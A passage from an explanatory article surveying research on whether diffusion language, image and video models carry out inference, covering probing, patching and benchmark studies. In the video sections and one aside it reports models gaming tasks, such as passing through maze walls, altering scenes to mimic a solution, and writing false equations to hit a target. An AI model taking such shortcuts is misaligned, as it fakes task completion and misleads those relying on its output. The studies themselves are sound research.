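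In programs, DiffusionGemma often wrote the function's name and the main loop first, then went back to fill in variables and comments above the loop. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) measured such orders over whole replies with a version of Kendall's τ that adjusts for ties, where 1 would be strict reading order. τ was between 0.43 and 0.60 for prose, code, mathematics and factual answers, and close to zero for JSON, a format for structured data. The sampler accepted about 13 to 26 tokens at once, so much of the order is missing even from a complete log.

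### The digit that disappears

The most striking of these runs contains an intermediate result that is missing from the finished text. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two, replacing any 3 in the units digit with "Gold". In the ordinary Fibonacci sequence, 5, 8, 13, 21 would become 5, 8, 1Gold, 21, so the model would need 13 to compute 21 but would not be allowed to print it.

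In successful runs, DiffusionGemma often put the 3 on the canvas first, worked out the later numbers, and replaced the 3 with "Gold" once those numbers stopped changing. An autoregressive model couldn't do this in its output. Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do the task at all without written reasoning.

The 3 behaves like an intermediate result in the sense used here, and someone who read only the final reply would miss it. The team describes it as causally necessary for the later numbers. That is plausible, but they tracked the model's predictions and didn't test whether changing the 3 to a 4 would also raise the next number. The network might also have computed several numbers in one pass and only displayed them in this order. The method sometimes failed, with "Gold" remaining the second or third candidate and never replacing the digit.

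These are all individual cases. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown how often DiffusionGemma behaves in these ways and which prompts cause it to.

### Several letters at once

In the forum study, the researchers also changed the blend during a run. They prompted DiffusionGemma to pick a letter between A and W and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. Without intervention, it wrote G and J. Partway through the run, the researchers raised the probability of H at the first letter's position but kept G the most probable. One step later, the second letter changed from J to K, which is three places after H.

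This is much stronger evidence than a log. The answer changed to the one that fits the altered letter, and H was never the leading candidate, so the less probable part of the blend must have carried the information. The researchers then raised several letters at once. The letters three places after them all rose together more often than expected by chance, so the network seems to have shifted several candidates in parallel.

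A network can do this without treating the candidates as separate hypotheses. Suppose it represents the alphabet as 26 points on a circle. Moving three letters forward then means rotating the circle by 3/26 of a turn, and rotation is a linear operation, so

rotate(0.6 × G + 0.4 × H) = 0.6 × J + 0.4 × K

One rotation of the blend shifts every letter in it. The researchers found no significant effect when the task was to multiply by three or take an absolute value. This fits the rotation explanation, because tripling an angle isn't a linear operation on points of a circle. Parallel reasoning about different solutions to a word problem would need more than a shared rotation.

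The researchers injected the letters themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that DiffusionGemma uses minor candidates on its own. To test whether it does, they asked it for a sentence whose words are in the same order when read backwards. The canvas first contained "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", and after a few steps it changed to "All for one and one for all". The second sentence started with almost no probability in the blend and gained it gradually. When the researchers kept removing that probability, the change didn't happen.

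Only the second sentence is a real palindrome. For the first to be one, its second half would have to reverse "leaves fall" to "fall leaves". The blend therefore helped the model replace a faulty answer with a correct one. But "all for one and one for all" is a famous phrase, so the model could have recalled it without building a palindrome.

The post also reports that tools from autoregressive models mostly work on DiffusionGemma. Probes trained on Gemma 4 to detect 56 concepts largely worked, as did steering directions and the Jacobian lens. This may be because DiffusionGemma began as Gemma 4, so the tools might not work on a diffusion model trained from scratch.

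### Blanks as working space

A masked diffusion model has no blend to pass on, but computation at its blank positions can still be useful within a step. He, Welleck and Fried (2026) tested this in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* by training small models in which a blank position could draw on the filled positions but not on other blanks. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra puzzles.

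"Latent tokens" are the blanks that a diffusion language model predicts but doesn't yet fill. In a related model, the number of latent tokens could be varied after training, and accuracy usually rose with more of them. One exception was a model trained directly on Sudoku puzzles, where adding them made little difference.

The same device also helps an autoregressive model. He and colleagues gave one a row of blanks for all the tokens still to come and trained it to predict every one of them, although it still committed only the next token, from left to right. The table shows the percentage of correct solutions. In the first column, the models had to produce a valid Sudoku grid from nothing:

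| Model | New Sudoku grids | Sudoku puzzles | Zebra | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 27.4 | 5.5 | 54.7 | 2.6 |
| Autoregressive with latent tokens | 78.3 | 53.6 | 68.8 | 8.6 |
| Diffusion, random order | 40.5 | 12.1 | 26.6 | 17.9 |
| Diffusion, most confident first | 86.4 | 80.2 | 96.9 | 27.3 |

Some of diffusion's apparent advantage therefore comes from predicting the unfinished part of the answer, which a left-to-right model can also learn to do. The rest seems to come mostly from the choice of order, because diffusion with a random order does worse than the improved autoregressive model on three of the four tasks.

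Extra room for computation doesn't explain the gain by itself. In a control on 36 × 36 Sudoku grids, researchers kept the blanks in the input but trained the model only to predict the next token, and adding more blanks then made it worse. The blanks, unlike the numbers from 1 to 300 that helped Claude and Gemini, seem to help because the model has learned to predict something about each blank's own cell.

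We would expect this if the blanks held intermediate results, such as which digits are still possible in a cell. But the experiment changes the whole pattern of attention, rather than altering one cell's candidates to see whether another cell's digit changes too. It shows that the network needs to process the unsolved cells together, but not what it computes about them.

### What changes when a model is converted

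Dream and DiffusionGemma both started as autoregressive models, so they may still use the methods they learned then. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares Qwen2.5 with Dream, and LLaMA 2 with a diffusion model made from it. For each model and task, it estimates how much each connection between components contributes to the answer and selects the 1,000 strongest.

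One task was to complete sentences such as "Priya and Sam sat down, and Sam handed the book to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. Qwen2.5 and Dream shared about 324 of their 1,000 strongest connections. Removing the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of others left it at 92.4%, so Dream evidently retained the core of Qwen2.5's method.

On Countdown, the number puzzle, the two models shared only about 16. The work also moved towards the start of the network. If A_l is the total contribution of layer l, its average depth is

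centre = Σ (l × A_l) / Σ A_l

and this fell from layer 16.5 in Qwen2.5 to 4.8 in Dream. The LLaMA pair changed in much the same way, from 17.1 to 5.3. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion reorganises the network for planning across the whole answer.

The change is clear, but planning is only one possible explanation for it. Dream worked on a sequence of blanks over many steps, so its early layers may have had to gather information that Qwen2.5 already had in the text to its left. The removal test was on the sentence task, so the Countdown result also depends more on estimated contributions. The move to earlier layers doesn't show which partial sums, if any, the network computes there.

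### Concepts that change after a word is fixed

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the activations of LLaDA and Dream with sparse autoencoders, which break each activation into a small number of features that often match concepts. Adding a feature's direction at every denoising step moved the text towards that concept, often more effectively than the same method did in autoregressive models. In Dream's deepest layer tested, a combined score for concept and fluency reached 0.38, compared with −0.02 for Qwen2.5. But the diffusion models had the direction added at each of 30 steps, and a text can mention a topic more often without any change in its reasoning.

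Their comparison of generation orders is more relevant to inference. Dream answered 800 GSM8K questions one token at a time. It solved 8% when it filled positions at random, 56% when it chose the position with the largest margin between the two most likely tokens, and 59% when it chose the position with the lowest entropy. In the two successful orders, the features at blank positions changed more early on and then settled. In the deep layers, the features at a position also kept changing after the sampler had committed its token.

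The network recomputes the activations for a committed "12" at every step, using whatever text has since appeared on both sides, whereas an autoregressive model would keep them fixed. The model could therefore use the 12 in new ways as the solution grows. The changes in activations could also be a side effect, since any change in nearby words will alter them. Wang and colleagues offer the link with accuracy only as a conjecture.

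### Copying from both directions

The clearest account of a mechanism comes from a much simpler task. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small diffusion models and matching autoregressive ones, then tested them on random token sequences that each appeared twice. If W X A Y occurs in one place and W X □ Y in another, the model can fill the blank by finding the matching neighbours and copying A. Because the tokens are random, it can't fill the blank from memorised phrases.

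The diffusion models did this in two stages:

1. In the first layer, some attention heads (separate units of the attention operation) record which token is to the left of the blank, and others record which is to the right. They do the same at every other position.
2. In the second layer, other heads find a position with the same neighbours and copy its token into the blank.

Models with one layer couldn't do it. Removing the main head for either neighbour caused a large drop in performance. When the researchers made the left neighbour point to A and the right one to B, the model gave A and B about the same probability. Removing one of the two heads then tipped the model towards the answer that the other head supported.

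The method worked equally well whether the complete copy came before or after the blank. With only the neighbours on the left visible, repetition made the right token about 9 times as probable in the diffusion model and 32 times in the autoregressive one. With neighbours on both sides visible, the diffusion model's figure rose to about 81, so its advantage came from seeing more of the text rather than using it better.

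These models also computed the share of the canvas that was still blank, although nobody had given them this quantity. A probe could read it from a single position after the first layer. Patching it from a nearly blank canvas into a fuller one made the model's predictions less certain, closing about 40% of the gap in certainty between the two on average, while a random change of the same size had little effect.

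Copying in this way is a small two-step inference by the working standard used here. The first stage produces an intermediate result, removing that result changes the answer in the expected direction, and the procedure works on sequences the model has never seen. But matching and copying are far simpler than solving a word problem, and the networks had at most three layers. Catruna and Radoi also point out that models without masks, which include DiffusionGemma, may not learn the same mechanism.

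### Refined guesses and intermediate results

Refining a guess can be inference. For example, one denoising step could produce a 12 and the next could subtract 2 from it. A log would then show the leading answer changing from an early guess to 10, but it would show the same change if the network had only become more certain of a familiar answer. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to change the 12 between the two steps and see whether the answer changes by the same amount.

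The letter experiment comes closest to this, but it involves only a single shift. The "Gold" runs involve several dependent steps but no intervention. Engels and colleagues list activation patching across denoising steps among the experiments still to be done, and it would be the natural way to combine an intervention with several dependent steps.

For ordinary replies, the evidence suggests that the blend is used mainly for refinement. Most of its probable tokens are close to words in the finished text, and one token per position is nearly enough. DiffusionGemma's answers are still more than guesses, because the network can compute a good deal within each pass and write intermediate results on the canvas. On hard problems, its answer often changed when researchers replaced the written reasoning with random tokens, so at least some of the computation seems to depend on text that people can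 read.

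## Do image and video diffusion models perform inference?

Image models produce no written reasoning that researchers could test for faithfulness. They also may not need inference to make most pictures. Many different pictures would satisfy a request for a car in a street, and a model could produce one by recombining parts of its training images. Researchers have therefore examined the models' activations and tested the models on puzzles that they must answer with an image or video.

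### Depth without depth data

The first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, was trained on pictures and captions without depth information. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested whether it had learned about depth anyway. They generated 1,000 images in 15 denoising steps each, kept 617 after removing unsuitable ones, such as distorted pictures, and trained linear probes on the model's activations. One probe predicted which pixels belonged to the main object, and another how far away each pixel was. The probes' labels came from separate networks that estimate both properties from a finished picture.

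They scored the object probe with the Dice coefficient,

D = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where A is the set of pixels the probe assigns to the object and B is the set in the label. A perfect match gives 1. The probe reached 0.85 at the last step, compared with at most 0.30 on a network with random weights. It had already reached 0.84 by step 5, when the picture still looks like static to a person.

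To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues picked a new position for the object. They changed the activations during the first five steps until the probe placed the object there, then let the model finish with the same prompt and starting noise. The object usually moved. Its median overlap with the new position was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for a null baseline.

The model computes a layout before the picture is visible, and changing the layout changes the picture to match. This meets the first two conditions of the working standard, but only for a single variable. A car's position doesn't follow from the prompt as a conclusion follows from premises, so the layout is a representation that inference could use, but computing it is not yet inference.

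### Three-legged trousers

Simpler image models seem to manage without any such layout. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, started from the puzzle that a diffusion model which met its training objective perfectly could produce nothing new. Given a noisy picture x, its best guess at the clean one would be

best guess = Σ wᵢ(x) × training image i

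where wᵢ(x) is the probability that x is a noisy copy of training image i. As the noise disappears, one of these weights approaches 1 and the model reproduces that image. Original pictures must therefore come from the ways in which real networks fall short of the objective.

Convolutional networks fall short of a perfect model because they compute each pixel only from its surroundings and apply the same rule everywhere in the picture. The best strategy under these restrictions is to compare the area around each pixel with small patches from all the training images, and to move the pixel towards the patches that match. Suppose the training set consists of one black image and one white image. A perfect model could produce only those two. A model with 3 × 3 patches can produce a great many more, because it can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of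 its own patch.

The theory predicts a finished picture from its starting noise without any training, although Kamb and Ganguli did calibrate its patch size to the real network. On four sets of small images, its predictions for the best-matching networks had a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. It also predicted clothes with the wrong number of limbs. Late in the run, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a trouser leg regardless of how many legs the picture already has.

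The patch theory's predictions were less accurate for a network with attention, which connects distant parts of a picture. Their median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory of pure copying. Stable Diffusion also has attention, so patches alone can't explain its pictures. But the patch theory does show that a model can produce a picture unlike anything in its training data without inference, so originality is poor evidence of inference.

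### Sudoku in handwriting

A Sudoku grid is harder to assemble from local patches, since a digit in one corner can rule out a digit in another. Wewer, Pogodzinski and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Reasoning with Denoising Models*, turned a million valid grids into pictures with handwritten digits and trained diffusion models to complete them. A standard model removes noise from the whole picture at the same rate. Theirs gives each cell its own noise level, so the same trained network can finish all the cells together or one after another. The table shows the percentage of test grids completed correctly, by number of missing cells:

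| Model and order | 1–27 missing | 28–54 missing | 55–81 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, all cells together | 99.4 | 53.6 | 0.8 |
| Separate noise levels, all cells together | 99.8 | 59.0 | 1.0 |
| Separate noise levels, random order | 99.8 | 56.8 | 2.4 |
| Separate noise levels, order based on rows, columns and blocks | 99.6 | 66.2 | 26.6 |
| Separate noise levels, most certain cell first | 99.8 | 75.4 | 51.6 |

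The failures still looked convincing, with well-drawn digits in an invalid grid. All the methods used 1,000 forward passes, so extra computation can't explain the rise from 1.0% to 51.6%. The finished cells must have helped with the remaining ones, as they did for the diffusion models that solve Sudoku as text. This is good evidence that intermediate results on the canvas affect the answer. The grids were also new to the model. A more direct test would change one finished digit and check whether the others change in response.

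The model still doesn't apply the rules reliably. A simple program that fills the most constrained cell first and never goes back completed 67.2% of the hardest grids. Order also doesn't always matter. In another task, where the picture had to contain polygons and digits giving the number of polygons and the number of corners, accuracy was between 14% and 19% in every order.

### Veo 3 and the maze

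Video seems better suited to step-by-step reasoning than a single image, because its frames come in order. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li et al., 2025) tested Google's video model Veo 3 without training it for any of the tasks. The model was given a starting image and an instruction, and the test was whether the eight-second video it generated solved the task. The paper compares the successive frames to the steps of a written chain of thought and calls the sequence a "chain of frames".

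"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" tested Veo 3 on 62 tasks, twelve times each. The model completed a 4 × 4 Sudoku in 67% of attempts and drove a robot to a marked area in 58%, but popped numbered bubbles in the right order in only 8%. The paper tested a few other tasks more systematically, including a maze in which a red circle has to slide to a green one while a program checks every frame for illegal moves. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5 × 5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

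A model given ten attempts can succeed by luck. Suppose it can move a circle along a corridor but picks a direction at random at every fork. If the route has three forks with two branches each, the model succeeds in one attempt out of eight on average, and at least once in ten attempts 74% of the time. Veo 2 failed mostly because it made illegal moves early on, so much of the improvement may have come from not crossing walls rather than from better planning.

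The other systematic tests gave mixed results:

- **Symmetry.** Veo 3 had to mirror a coloured pattern onto the empty half of a grid, with every cell correct. On random patterns, its success rate on a single attempt ranged from 4% to 68% depending on how the researchers worded the request.
- **Analogies.** The model saw one object change and had to change another in the same way. It handled changes of colour and size, but on reflections and rotations it scored below the 33% expected from guessing. It tended to reflect or rotate the object about the wrong axis.

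Some of these results may come from a different model, because Google's service uses a language model to rewrite prompts before they reach Veo. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku. However, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the image, couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry task or the robot task. They treat their scores as a lower limit on what Veo can do, which is plausible because the scores depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. That dependence also shows that Veo is still a long way from applying a procedure reliably.

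### Reaching the goal through the wall

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached a more negative conclusion. Its benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 items in 12 categories, from geometry to medical images. Six video models generated six videos per item, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them from 0 to 4. OpenAI's Sora 2 did best, averaging 1.72, and Veo 3 averaged 1.45. Sora 2's videos scored 2.32 for visual stability but only 0.59 for following the instructions.

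Guo and colleagues describe this as mostly "pattern replay" and not genuine reasoning. The low scores don't establish that, because the benchmark doesn't compare the videos with training data, and a model can fail without replaying anything. Automatic grading can also be unreliable. *Wan-R1* (2026) describes a smaller grading model that passed a flawed maze video as free of glitches, apparently because the video showed a recognisable maze and something moving towards the goal.

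The examples are more informative than the scores. Veo 3 could trace a short path with few branches but nearly always failed on long paths with many branches. In a task about handling a cucumber, it created a new cucumber instead of using the one in the picture. *VGI-Bench* (2026) reports similar shortcuts in newer tests. Cars left their tracks and drove through walls, a second car appeared halfway through a maze, and some models altered the scene until it looked like the solution.

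Such videos resemble written reasoning that reaches the right answer by invalid steps. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, reports that in tests with a successor to MME-CoF, final-answer accuracy can rise while the earlier frames stay inconsistent. Anyone who grades only the last frame will therefore overestimate these models.

*Video Models Reason Early* (2026) classified the failures of two open video models in mazes. On the smallest mazes, 77.5% of HunyuanVideo's failures involved breaking the rules, such as entering a forbidden area. For Wan2.2 the figure was 32.5%, and in most of its other failures it followed a plausible route but the video ended before it reached the goal. On the largest mazes, most of Wan2.2's failures also involved breaking the rules. When the legal route was too long to finish within the video, it tended to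 reach the goal by breaking them, much as the small language model in the Countdown experiment wrote false equations to reach its target.

### Frames or denoising steps

Most video diffusion models denoise all the frames together, with attention running both forwards and backwards in time. The comparison with a chain of thought assumes instead that a model works out early frames before later ones.

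Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, argue that the solution forms across denoising steps instead. After each step, they calculated the clean film that the network was currently predicting,

predicted film = noisy film − σ × v

where σ is the noise level and v is the network's output. In one early prediction, a robot took both the upper and the lower route through a maze, and the upper route faded over later steps. They found several competing candidates in 72% of 200 examples. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports the same pattern in another video model and in a model that generates text and images.

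Wang and colleagues interpret this as a search that explores several solutions and discards the worse ones. A simpler explanation is that the network is trained to predict the average of all the clean videos that fit the noisy one, like the weighted average in Kamb and Ganguli's formula. If two routes are equally likely, that average shows both of them faintly, even if the network never compares them. Wang and colleagues object that ordinary blur has no clear meaning, whereas these candidates are coherent solutions. But an average of two coherent videos would also show two coherent routes.

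They also replaced parts of the video with noise. Doing this to every frame at a single denoising step cut the score on a reasoning benchmark from 0.685 to below 0.3, while doing it to a single frame at every step lowered it much less. This is evidence against the view that reasoning proceeds strictly frame by frame, since noise in one frame should then disrupt every later frame. It is weaker evidence that reasoning happens in the denoising steps, because putting noise in every frame destroys the whole video, which would harm any video, even one that required no reasoning.

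A patching experiment gives clearer causal evidence about a simpler ability. The researchers ran the model on two arrangements of objects and swapped the activations of one middle layer during the first denoising step. This swap alone reversed which object the model picked out. The model had therefore identified its target within a single forward pass, before any visible search.

### Five balls in a box

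A chain of dependent events is a better test of whether denoising steps can build on each other. *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (Diaz Chao, Preechakul et al., 2026) trained models on videos of balls bouncing around a box. With five balls, each collision changes the ones that follow, whereas a single ball's position at any time can be calculated from a formula without working through the earlier bounces.

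For each frame, they ran an exact simulation from the balls' positions and speeds five frames earlier in the generated video, then measured how far the generated balls were from the simulated ones. They used this short window so that a small early mistake wouldn't count again in every later frame.

With five balls, models that denoised all the frames together made larger errors as the films got longer. Balls merged, swapped colours or passed through each other. With one ball, the errors hardly grew, so length alone wasn't the problem. More denoising steps helped only up to about 50, and even 200 didn't close the gap. Generating the film in order, a few frames at a time, improved the results. Adding layers also helped, more than widening the existing ones.

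Diaz Chao and colleagues also explain why more denoising steps don't help. At the first step, a perfect network would predict the average of all possible futures. If the opening frames determine everything that follows, only one future is possible, so the network would predict it immediately and later steps could not improve the prediction. An imperfect network might still improve its estimate from step to step, but in the experiments that improvement soon stopped. Svete and Sabharwal proved a similar result for masked language models that fill positions in random order.

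These results are compatible with the competing routes in the maze, because denoising steps can settle which of several routes the video shows even if they can't carry out a long calculation in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

In *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) found that in video models that generate frames in order, the early layers compute nearly the same features at every denoising step, while the deeper layers mostly render the current frame. They built a model that computes how each frame follows from earlier ones only once per frame, then renders the frame over several denoising steps. Its quality matched or exceeded that of strong existing models. In this design, any chain of inference has to run from frame to frame.

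### One move at a time

Fixing earlier frames only helps if they show the information needed for the next step. *Memento* (2026) therefore has a model write its intermediate results into the picture. On a series of additions, a chain of clips scored zero when each clip passed its last frame to the next without the written results.

In *ViDecide*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to solve puzzles in which each frame shows the whole position, such as Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes onto targets. The model generates the video one short segment at a time, with each segment depending on all the earlier ones, and ends it by generating a special final frame. A solution counted only if it reached the goal and every move was legal. Generating segments in order raised the average success rate by 48 points over generating all the frames together.

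They also concentrated training on high noise levels, where the next position is hidden and the network has to work it out instead of sharpening a visible picture. Finally, when one of the model's videos failed, they went back a few moves, generated new continuations until one succeeded, and trained the model to make the successful move from the same noise that had produced the bad one. Together, these changes raised the average from 23.3% to 83.8%.

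This is the closest video models have come to meeting all three conditions. The intermediate positions are visible, later segments depend on them by design, and the model solved larger puzzles and layouts outside its training range. Researchers could test the second condition directly by moving a box in a finished frame and checking whether the video continues correctly from the new position.

The result doesn't apply to video models in general, because this model was trained on thousands of correct solutions to the same kinds of puzzle. Zhang and colleagues found that leading commercial models still rarely produce valid solutions to such puzzles. Seedance 2.5, for example, made physically impossible moves to reach the required arrangement.
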